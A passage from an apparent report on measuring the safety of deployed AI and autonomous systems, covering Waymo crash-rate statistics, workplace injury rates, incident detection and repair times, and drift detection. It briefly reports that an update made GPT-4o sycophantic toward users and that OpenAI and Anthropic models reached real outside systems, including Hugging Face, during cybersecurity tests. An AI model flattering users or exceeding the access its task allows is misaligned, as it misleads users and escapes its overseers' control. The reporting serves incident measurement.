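Three crashes give an interval of 0.6 to 8.8, or about 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles. The upper limit is less than a sixth of the human benchmark. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the reduction is between 85% and 99%. The finding that Waymo's cars have fewer of these crashes is solid even with only three events, because the expected number was so much larger. The 95% figure for the reduction is much less certain.

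Waymo tested how the amount of human driving data affects uncertainty, using an earlier set of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, adding billions more barely changes the interval, because almost all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's small number of crashes.

Results for single cities need more caution. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction, based on no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the local human benchmark of 0.22. Human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes over that distance, with about a 15% chance of having none. Los Angeles also shows a 100% reduction, but this is very unlikely to be luck because it covers 67.1 million miles, over which human drivers would be expected to have about ten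 such crashes.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's own crashes are relatively easy to count, but the human benchmark is harder to estimate because drivers don't report every crash and nobody records exactly where and when they drive. Waymo makes three main adjustments.

A fair comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers first requires the same definition of a crash for both. US regulators require companies like Waymo to report any contact that allegedly caused any property damage, whereas most data on human drivers come from police reports, which leave out many minor collisions. Comparing all of Waymo's reports with police data would make its cars look far worse than they are. Waymo instead compares injuries, airbag deployments, and serious injuries or deaths, which both sources record. To identify serious injuries, it requests the police report for each crash that may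 have caused one and applies the same injury codes that the human data use.

Waymo also corrects its human benchmark for crashes not reported to police. The regulator NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded one. With this correction, the benchmark for crashes with any injury is 3.77 per million miles. The rate for Waymo's cars is 0.67, which is 82% lower. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't correct its benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons slightly less favorable to its cars.

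The last adjustment is for location. The benchmark uses passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates, and weights each area by how much Waymo drives there. The human rate of serious-injury crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so a fleet that moved from Phoenix to San Francisco could look four times as dangerous without driving any worse. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the 58 crashes expected of human drivers. Even if the San Francisco benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction would fall only from 95% to 93%.

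### Criticism of the comparison

Waymo chose the methods and did the calculations, so outside checks carry extra weight. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, did its own study in 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's main result as 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's figures for injuries, but it covers crashes in general. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early study by Waymo's researchers that had a similar pattern. Over 7.1 million miles, the study found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Anyone quoting a reduction should therefore say which crashes it covers. Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells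 Half of the AV Safety Story*, write that Waymo claims "over 90% fewer collisions", although Waymo's overall figure above 90% is for serious-injury crashes.

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects to the IIHS result because crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Waymo responds to such doubts by publishing the identifier of each crash report it uses, so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that IIHS itself regards the data as promising but narrow, and that an insurance trade association wants credible figures on claims, their causes and repair costs before its members price automated miles differently.

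*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among human drivers overall. This comparison could favour Waymo because its cars are newer, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% against human drivers in recent models with modern safety features. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent, but it uses a different data source from the crash comparison.

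It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare Waymo's cars with. Perren and colleagues describe three standards that the UK's law commissions have considered: a competent and careful driver, a driver who doesn't cause a crash through their own fault, and the average driver. Waymo uses the average, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it wants to measure how its service changes the present level of harm, and that nobody has good local data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are reasonable, but showing that Waymo's cars are safer than a careful driver would require other evidence.

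Critics have also pointed out that Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, with nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether the car has a passenger, also fell by 82%. This makes it unlikely that empty cars explain much of the difference. The effect of time of day is less clear. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for this because the mileage data don't record the hour. The adjustment could favour Waymo or human drivers, depending on how much of Waymo's driving happens at night. Neither side of the comparison includes driving in snow, so the results don't apply to snowy cities.

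The serious-injury count may be incomplete, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it can't obtain a police report in time. With only three confirmed crashes, a few unknown ones could change the rate considerably. But even if there were three more, the upper limit for six crashes would be about 13, still 77% below the 58 expected of human drivers.

The overall rate also pools many versions of the software. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of its total comes from the first half of 2026. If a recent version were less safe, the average might not show it for some time. Waymo replies, correctly, that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a statistical test. It uses other tests before each release.

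Injury crashes are common enough to make a breakdown by crash type more practical. Koopman and Widen's worry that a system could be safer overall while hurting more pedestrians doesn't seem to apply here. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against 93 expected, and 9 that injured cyclists, against 65. Front-to-rear crashes showed the smallest reduction, with 88 against 169 expected. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. Readers who saw only these shares might conclude that Waymo's cars are prone to front-to-rear crashes, when the cars have them at about half the human rate.

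*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares such shares because most robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage. The method covers every company that reports crashes to NHTSA, but it can't show whether any company's vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers.

A crash rate also leaves out the blocked fire engines and passed school buses described earlier. If a Waymo car makes two other vehicles swerve into each other but isn't touched itself, the comparison excludes that crash because police data on human drivers exclude such crashes too. Yarin and Anand, who worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue that a ride can go badly wrong for the passenger without a collision.

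### What the mileage shows about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than serious injuries, so they take far more miles to assess. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how many. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, the bound on its death rate falls to that level when

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

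This calculation is equivalent to the rule of three, which also gives 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles). A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't establish the safety of their cars by test driving before release.

A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. A fleet with a death rate similar to that of human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%. It would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers.

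*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of billions of miles relied on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection barely affects Kalra and Paddock's main examples, which involve roughly 40 deaths or more, enough for the normal approximation to work. It matters for a fleet that is much safer than human drivers. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, their formula gives about 180 million miles, which can't be right because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. An exact calculation shows that the fleet would need about 578 million miles to have a good chance of proving it is safer.

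Waymo's 271.3 million miles nearly match the number in Kalra and Paddock's simplest case, but that case requires no deaths. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, saying it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. It counts fatal crashes in the category of serious injury or worse, so the three crashes in that category could include anywhere from zero to three fatal ones. Three would put Waymo's rate at about the 2013 national average, and even with none, the mileage would be slightly too low to show that Waymo is no worse than that average. The data on serious injuries are strong evidence that Waymo's cars seriously injure fewer people, and it would be surprising if their death rate were higher, but there aren't yet enough miles to be sure.

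The result also depends on the benchmark. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an accident rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022, but this must be a death rate, since the same paper puts crashes at 2.1 per million miles. With 1.34 as the benchmark, the simplest case needs only about 224 million miles, which Waymo has passed. The blog Driverless Future objects that Kalra and Paddock counted deaths, when one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead would lower the human rate and raise the required mileage. Neither figure is ideal for Waymo, because national data include motorways and rural roads, while Waymo's published comparison covers only city streets.

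Simulation is one way to compensate for the shortage of miles. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The test covers the relevant events, fatal crashes, but it depends on the simulation being realistic and can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

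### Injury rates at work

Industrial companies have used incident rates for much longer than AI developers have. The best known in the United States is the total recordable incident rate, which is the number of recordable incidents per 200,000 hours worked, or about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A recordable incident is a work-related injury or illness that needs more than first aid, or that leads to lost consciousness, time off work, restricted duties or a job transfer. Companies use the rate to choose contractors and judge managers.

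Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, argue that the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is too noisy to measure safety performance. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 5.66. If it has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, its rate doubles, but the increase is not statistically significant. To report a rate of 1.0 reliably to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 people working for a year.

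Their interval comes from an approximation that differs from the exact method when there is only one injury, although they describe the two as "practically indistinguishable". The exact interval is 0.03 to 5.57, so their lower limit is much too high. Correcting it strengthens their argument about noise.

The same test is useful to an operator. Suppose a chatbot has three serious incidents in one quarter and six in the next, with the same amount of use. If the underlying rate hasn't changed, each of the nine incidents was equally likely to fall in either quarter, and the chance of a split of six to three or worse, in either direction, is about 51%. The second quarter would need 12 incidents for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. An operator shouldn't wait for a significant difference before investigating a serious incident, but it shouldn't credit a new policy when the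 count falls from six to three.

Hallowell and colleagues also analysed records from ten construction companies. They fitted a statistical model to each company's past injury rates and tested how well it predicted later ones. The best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, and they concluded that the rate is 96% to 98% random. That is a strong conclusion, since a poor model would also predict badly. Reasonable predictions required at least 100 months of data, and they found no association between the injury rate and deaths.

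The stated size of their dataset can't be right. They report 3.26 trillion hours of work over 15 years. At 2,000 hours a year per full-time worker, this would require about 109 million workers, or nearly 11 million at each of the ten companies, which is far more than any company in the world employs. An earlier version, Hallowell and colleagues (2020), gives the period as 17 years in one place and 15 in another, but 17 years would still require 96 million workers. The figure is most likely a thousand times too large, since 3.26 billion hours would imply a plausible total of about 109,000 workers across the ten companies, but neither version confirms this.

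The error doesn't affect the confidence intervals, which come from a formula, but it matters for the finding about deaths. Trillions of hours would contain so many deaths that a real association would be hard to miss. A dataset a thousand times smaller may contain too few deaths to reveal a modest association.

### Do injuries predict deaths?

Unlike Hallowell and colleagues, Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020) found an association in their research on US mines. *Lagging or leading?* followed 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017 and tested whether injuries and near misses in one year predicted a fatal event in the next, after allowing for hours worked. Each additional injury that led to lost or restricted days raised the odds of a fatal event by 2%, each less serious reportable injury by 4%, and each near miss by 3%. Permanently disabling injuries had no significant effect.

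Each effect is small, but ten more near misses would raise the odds of a fatal event by about a third. Fatal events are so rare that even a mine with raised odds will probably not have one the following year. There were only 413 among all the mines over the whole period, so incident counts are more useful for deciding which mines to inspect first than for predicting a death at a particular mine. The models adjusted only for hours, not for the type of mine. Some kinds of mining may cause more injuries and more deaths than others. If so, injuries would still help to predict deaths, but preventing minor injuries wouldn't necessarily prevent deaths.

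The detailed findings differ between studies. Earlier research on an overlapping set of mines, from 2000 to 2012, found that permanently disabling injuries predicted fatal events but less serious injuries did not, the reverse of the later result. Only near misses were significant predictors in both. Yorio and colleagues also cite studies of construction and aviation in which fewer reported incidents were associated with more deaths, perhaps because pressure to report low numbers had led people to hide problems.

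The mining and construction studies may both be right, because they tested different things. Yorio and colleagues compared thousands of mines, some much more dangerous than others. Hallowell and colleagues tested whether changes in ten companies' injury rates tracked deaths. An injury count could help to separate dangerous sites from safe ones but still be almost useless for judging whether a particular site improved last year. Cooper reviews the evidence on both sides in *Take with a large pinch of salt* and considers the question open. He also cites estimates that companies fail to report about half of recordable incidents to the regulator, which would make any real association look weaker in the data.

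Cooper suggests tracking a separate rate for serious injuries and deaths together with events that could have caused them. At most companies, a rate based only on actual serious injuries would rest on very few events and have a wide interval. Including potential cases raises the count, but someone has to judge how badly each event could have ended.

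## Time to detect, contain and fix a problem

An incident rate measures how often things go wrong but not how long each problem lasts. Two hospitals might each find one fault a year in their triage software. If one repairs it in a day and the other in three months, patients at the second hospital are exposed to the fault for about ninety times as long. Operators therefore also track how quickly they detect and fix problems. These figures depend heavily on when operators start and stop timing.

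### When the clock starts and stops

Suppose the clinic described earlier installs an update that misfiles some reports of chest pain.

| Date | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Start | The update goes live |
| March 11 | Detected | A nurse notices a misfiled message and reports it |
| March 12 | Acknowledged | An engineer takes charge of the case |
| March 13 | Contained | A temporary rule sends every message that mentions chest pain to a nurse |
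| March 25 | Fixed | A retrained model goes live |
| April 22 | Verified | An audit of four weeks of messages finds no misfiled reports |

The time to detect is 10 days. The time to remediate, measured from detection until the audit shows that the fix works, is 42 days. The clinic could also truthfully say that it contained the problem one day after an engineer took the case, that it released a fix in 14 days, or that the whole episode lasted 52 days. Anyone comparing two operators needs to know which of these measures each one reports.

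Software companies often report "MTTR", which can stand for mean time to recovery, repair or resolution. *Incident Metrics*, a handbook page from the code-hosting company GitLab, measures time only up to mitigation and sets a target of less than 30 minutes. This works for an outage, because most of the harm ends when the service returns, but it works less well for faulty decisions. The clinic's temporary rule did not help patients whose messages the software had already misfiled, so someone also had to review the messages from March 1 to March 13.

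The start of a problem is harder to date than its end because the operator usually has to reconstruct it afterwards. The legal reporting deadlines described earlier avoid this difficulty by starting when the company discovers an incident, or later, so a company that notices a problem months late can still report it on time.

### Kinds of fix

The clinic could have reinstalled the previous version of its software on March 11. A rollback like this is often the fastest fix, and staff already know how the old version behaves. But it removes whatever the update improved, and it helps only if the update introduced the problem.

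The temporary rule is a filter that catches dangerous messages but leaves the fault in the model, so a message about "tightness near my heart" might get past it. Retraining can remove the fault, but it takes longer and can introduce new faults, so it needs the most testing. A policy change affects only how people use the software, for example by having staff read every billing message within an hour, and it works only as long as staff keep doing it.

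An operator that switches from retraining to filters will report faster fixes even if it removes fewer faults. The log should therefore record the kind of fix as well as the date.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, studied failures in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024 and found that quick fixes were common. Engineers call such failures "incidents" whether or not they harm anyone. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes were code changes. Engineers under time pressure preferred faster measures, such as rollbacks, and may have repaired some of the bugs later.

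In April 2025, OpenAI combined two quick measures after an update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. The model flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, to reduce the harm, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI thus detected the problem about three days after the release began and completed the rollback after about five.

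Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway, because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. If the testers' remarks count as detection, OpenAI detected the problem before the release, and the delay came from the decision to launch.

Five days is fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The clinic's problem lasted ten times as long but affected far fewer people. Operators can show this difference in scale by reporting both the number of days before containment and the number of conversations or decisions in that time.

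### Problems that nobody has noticed yet

Automatic monitors are better at detecting an unresponsive server than at detecting fluent but harmful answers from a chatbot. At Microsoft, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of failures in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The monitors for generative AI also raised more false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%).

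Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to monitors adapted from other kinds of service. But nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, so their newness may explain some of the gap. The failures also took 72% longer to mitigate on average, partly because cases that people report often go to the wrong team first. Microsoft's monitors may have improved since the data ended in early 2024.

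Some problems go unnoticed until someone looks for them. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic began reviewing records of its own cybersecurity tests on July 23. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by July 24 the company had found three incidents in which its models gained access to real outside systems, the earliest in April. Detection took one day from the start of the review, but three to four months from the earliest incident. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

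In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. The company's first search had covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of records, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for at least six months, so including it would have raised Anthropic's average time to detect, even though the company was now searching more thoroughly. Conversely, an operator that never looks for old problems will detect only the obvious ones, and quickly, so its average will be low. A report of time to detect therefore needs to state coverage, meaning the share of systems, uses or events that the operator monitors.

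### Why the average misleads

Suppose an operator closes five cases after 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 days, for an average of 4 days. A sixth case has been open for 200 days, but the report leaves it out because it has no closing date. If the team resolves it the next morning, the average rises to about 37 days. Fixing the oldest problem therefore makes the reported average worse, and a manager whose bonus depends on that average has a reason to leave the case open.

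Research can have the same gap. Chen and colleagues excluded cases that were still active because their records were incomplete. The exclusion probably matters less in a study that covers almost four years, but the excluded cases are likely to include some of the longest.

Even with every case included, the average understates how long users wait. The six cases add up to about 220 days of trouble, and 200 of those days belong to one case. A person who runs into a problem on a random day will probably run into that one. Brooker (2026) gives a formula for the average time such a person waits for the repair. If *X* is the length of a problem and E means the average, the wait is

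E[*X*²] / (2 E[*X*]).

This comes to about 91 days for the six cases. The formula squares the length of each problem, so one very long problem counts for much more than several short ones.

According to Dark Reading, average repair time as a measure came from manufacturing, where machines fail in fairly predictable ways and repairs take similar amounts of time. Problems in complex software vary much more.

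### Better measures

The median, the middle value when the cases are ordered by length, is less sensitive to extreme cases. It is 4 days for the five closed cases and 4.5 days for all six. The operator can calculate the six-case median before the sixth case closes, because once that case has been open for more than 6 days, its final length no longer affects the median.

The median barely reflects the long case, so a report should also give an upper percentile, such as the 90th. This is the time within which 90% of cases close. In the example, only five of the six cases have closed, so the operator can't yet give an exact figure and should report it as "more than 200 days".

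A list of open cases with their ages and severity is even simpler. A manager who reads "one severe case, open for 200 days" knows what to do next, but wouldn't know that from an average. An operator can also set a time limit for each severity grade, such as two days to contain a severe problem, and count the open cases that have passed it.

A survival curve uses both open and closed cases to estimate the share still open after each number of days. Medical researchers use the same method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose four cases closed after 2, 4, 6 and 15 days, and four others have been open for 3, 10, 30 and 90 days. At each age when a case closed, the operator multiplies the previous share by (1 − *d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of cases that closed at that age and *n* is the number known to have been open until then.

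| Days since detection | Cases known to be open until then (*n*) | Cases closed (*d*) | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 73% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 58% |
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 39% |

The case that has been open for 3 days counts in the first row but not in the second, because nobody knows yet whether it will still be open on day 4. The estimated median is 15 days, the point at which the curve first falls below 50%. The closed cases alone have a median of 5 days. The estimate is rough because there are only eight cases. The method also assumes that new cases will close about as fast as older ones did, which won't be true if a harder kind of fault has appeared.

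None of these measures shows whether the fixes worked. If the same fault returns ten times and the team patches it within two days each time, the log lists ten fast repairs instead of one problem that lasted for months. The operator should also report the recurrence rate (the share of fixed problems that return within a set period) and link each return to the original case.

### Telling improvement from chance

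Operators often use repair times to judge whether a new tool or procedure has helped. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE*, published by Google, used simulations to test whether this works. The data came from three companies, which had 173, 103 and 609 software outages in 2019 (Nash, 2022, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*). Each simulation took two random samples of outages, shortened every outage in one of them by 10%, and compared the two, so there was always a real improvement to detect.

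According to the results Blameless quotes, the average repair time looked worse after the improvement in 38% of simulations for the first company, 40% for the second and 20% for the third.

*Measuring Incident Duration* (Benninghoff, 2025) gives figures for the second company that help to explain this. Half of its outages lasted about an hour or less, but one in twenty lasted about nine hours or more. Benninghoff fits a curve to these figures with an average of about two and a half hours, so a 10% improvement would shorten the average by about 15 minutes. With about 50 outages in each sample, the difference between the two averages would typically vary by about an hour through chance alone.

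Davidovič also found apparent improvements in simulations where nothing had changed. The median and the 95th percentile didn't work well either. They describe a set of cases better than the average does, but they are still unreliable when there are few cases.

The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which collects public reports of software failures, also contains many short outages and a few very long ones. Its 2021 report drew on 1,803 incident reports from 598 organisations, according to ITOps Times, and its 2022 report drew on nearly 10,000 incidents. The sample isn't representative because companies choose what to publish, but Davidovič's data shows the same pattern, which makes it more credible.

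The VOID reports recommend that organisations stop using average repair times. Nash, who works on the database, calls duration "shallow data" because two outages of the same length can differ greatly in how confusing and risky they were for the people repairing them. She suggests recording how many people and teams each outage involved, and paying more attention to customer feedback.

Benninghoff thinks giving up on durations goes too far. He ran his own simulations using the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the durations and so gives less weight to extreme cases. Reliably detecting a 10% improvement took about 4,000 outages before the change and 4,000 after. A company with 100 outages a year would need 80 years to collect all 8,000. But 100 outages before and 100 after were enough to detect a halving of repair times in 97% of simulations.

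This is a reasonable middle position, though many operators of AI systems will have far fewer than 100 serious problems a year. With 20 in each year, the same method would detect a halving only about 40% of the time, so these operators will learn more from reading the individual cases.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses is unusually well documented and shows how much time can pass between releasing a fix and verifying it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's own account to the regulator. A software release dated August 20, 2025 introduced the fault and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking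 the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its stop signals out.

The first known event was on September 22, and Waymo says its own monitoring identified it. A Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta that day, possibly in the same event. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, a local television station aired video of a car driving around a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October in response to a media report. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while looking into a rise in such events. On October 30 the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule.

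On November 5, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that software updates were in place. Five of the 19 violations the district documented came after that letter. "Waymo's software updates are clearly not working as intended," the district's lawyer wrote, as quoted in TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. But according to the recall report, Waymo began installing the fix on November 5 and didn't reach the last car until November 17, so some of the five violations may have involved cars that didn't have it yet.

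Waymo could report its response time as 44 days, from the first known event until it started installing the fix, or as 56 days, until it finished. Counting from the faulty release until the installation finished gives 89 days. All three periods end before anyone had shown that the fix worked.

The district also asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure the cars would obey the law. This would have contained the problem whether or not the software update worked, but Waymo refused. It told Axios that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. In December, after every affected car had received the update, Waymo filed the recall mentioned earlier.

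CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports another violation in Austin on December 1, two weeks after the last car received the fix. Two more followed on January 12 and 14, 2026.

The January 12 case had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates this finding because the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause.

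Recurrence should be counted by hazard as well as by cause, because the operator's safety claim covers the whole system, including the remote workers. An engineer might not count the January 12 incident as a recurrence, because the fault Waymo had repaired was in the car's software, but the danger to a child crossing the road was the same.

None of these violations led to a collision, so they did not show up in crash rates. Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes stayed far below that of human drivers throughout. Much of the evidence came from outsiders, including the television station and the school district, whose buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally. Those cameras also recorded thousands of violations in Austin that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. On January 12, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's cars may well do better than human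 drivers at stopping for school buses, but violation counts can't establish this without data on how often each group encounters a stopped bus.

On November 9, 2026, almost a year after the last car received the fix, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether it had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. If NHTSA's count includes the 14 Austin violations from before the letter, it must also include at least 15 later ones.

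Waymo replied that it had received no citations involving school buses since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation doesn't always lead to a citation. The first known violation, in September 2025, didn't lead to one. Better evidence would be a count of the stopped school buses Waymo's cars have encountered since March, with video of each encounter. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation would put the true rate below about one in a thousand.

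## Drift flags: detecting that data or behaviour has changed

A repair can't start until someone notices the problem, which can take months, as the cases above show. Counting errors is slow because ground truth often arrives late. A drift flag is an alert meant to shorten this delay. It goes off when a measure of drift crosses a threshold. Drift is a change after deployment in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and outcomes, or in the system's own behaviour. Most flags don't need ground truth, so they can go off within days, but much of the change they detect is harmless.

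### What can drift

In winter, more of the clinic's patients write about coughs. The software's inputs have changed, but a message about a cough still needs the same response. If the clinic's doctors start prescribing a drug that can cause dangerous bleeding, a message about "a few bruises", which used to be routine, now needs a call the same day. Engineers call this concept drift, because the same input now has a different correct answer. The system itself can also change, for example if the vendor replaces the model without telling the clinic.

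| What changes | Example | Can the operator see it without ground truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More messages about coughs | Yes, by comparing recent messages with older ones |
| Relation between inputs and outcomes | Bruises become a warning sign | Not directly; staff may start correcting the software more often |
| The system | The vendor replaces the model | Yes, by rerunning stored messages and comparing the outputs |

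If *x* is the input and *y* the correct answer, input drift is a change in P(*x*) and concept drift is a change in P(*y*|*x*). A monitor that receives only *x* can't detect a change in P(*y*|*x*). For example, if the correct priority for patients with bruises changes but patients mention bruises as often as before, the input statistics will stay level while the software sends the wrong people to the back of the queue.

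Several things often change at once. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely used algorithm for predicting sepsis began to produce more alerts, which probably disrupted care, according to *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. Both the patient population and what a fever indicated had changed.

### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) compares how a quantity is spread over a set of bins now with how it was spread in a baseline period. If *b* is a bin's share in the baseline and *c* its current share, the index is the sum over all bins of

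(*c* − *b*) × ln(*c*/*b*).

Suppose the clinic's software puts each message into one of four risk bands.

| Risk band | Baseline | Current | *c* − *b* | ln(*c*/*b*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 30% | −0.10 | −0.288 | 0.029 |
| Moderate | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very high | 10% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.069 |

The index is about 0.098. Operators treat anything below 0.1 as stable by convention, so no alert goes off. Yet the share of messages in the riskiest band has doubled. At a million messages a year, that means 200,000 very-high-risk messages instead of 100,000.

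The index is also unaffected by the order of the bands. It would still be 0.098 if the lowest-risk band had doubled instead and the highest had shrunk from 40% to 30%. The index also depends on how the operator divides the bands. Merging the four into two, whose shares change from 70% and 30% to 60% and 40%, lowers it to 0.044.

Changes in rare categories barely affect the index. In the earlier example, 0.5% of messages reported chest pain. If that share doubled to 1%, an index with one bin for chest pain and one for everything else would be about 0.0035. An operator who cares about chest pain should therefore track that share separately, with its own threshold.

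A baseline that moves forward with time is useful for detecting sudden breaks but can miss slow drift entirely. If the very-high band grows by one percentage point a month for ten months, comparing each month with the previous one never gives an index above about 0.0012, while comparing the last month with the original baseline gives 0.098.

### Tests for scores, images and streams

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every possible score, it compares the shares of old and new cases at or below that score, then takes the largest gap. In the example, 40% of old messages and 30% of new ones fall in the low band, so the gap there is 10 percentage points. With *n* cases in each period, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/*n*). The threshold is 19 points for 100 messages and 10 points for about 370, so the same change would go unflagged in a small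 clinic and raise an alert in a larger one.

The KS test handles one number at a time, but an X-ray has millions of pixels. Engineers therefore usually use a neural network to condense each image into a shorter list of numbers, then compare the old and new lists using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic based on the similarity between pairs of images. If the new images come from the same source as the old, an old image should be about as similar to a new one, on average, as to another old one. The squared MMD is the average similarity among old images, plus the average among new images, minus twice the average between old and new. If the first two averages are each 0.60 and the third is 0.50, the result is 0.20. To test whether 0.20 could be due to chance, a program shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculates. If only 1% of the shuffles give 0.20 or more, the *p*-value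 is about 0.01.

Other detectors work on a stream of data and don't need fixed periods. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values, such as whether the software rated each message urgent. It tries many ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it raises an alert and drops the older part. In the basic version, with *n*₀ and *n*₁ values in the two parts, *n* values in all and a chosen error level δ, the limit is

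√[½ (1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁) ln(4*n*/δ)].

With 1,000 values on each side and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.11, so the share of urgent messages would have to change by about 11 percentage points to trigger an alert. Practical versions use a tighter limit that takes the variance into account. Because the window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after an alert, the operator doesn't have to guess whether drift will be fast or slow.

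### Why harmless changes raise alerts

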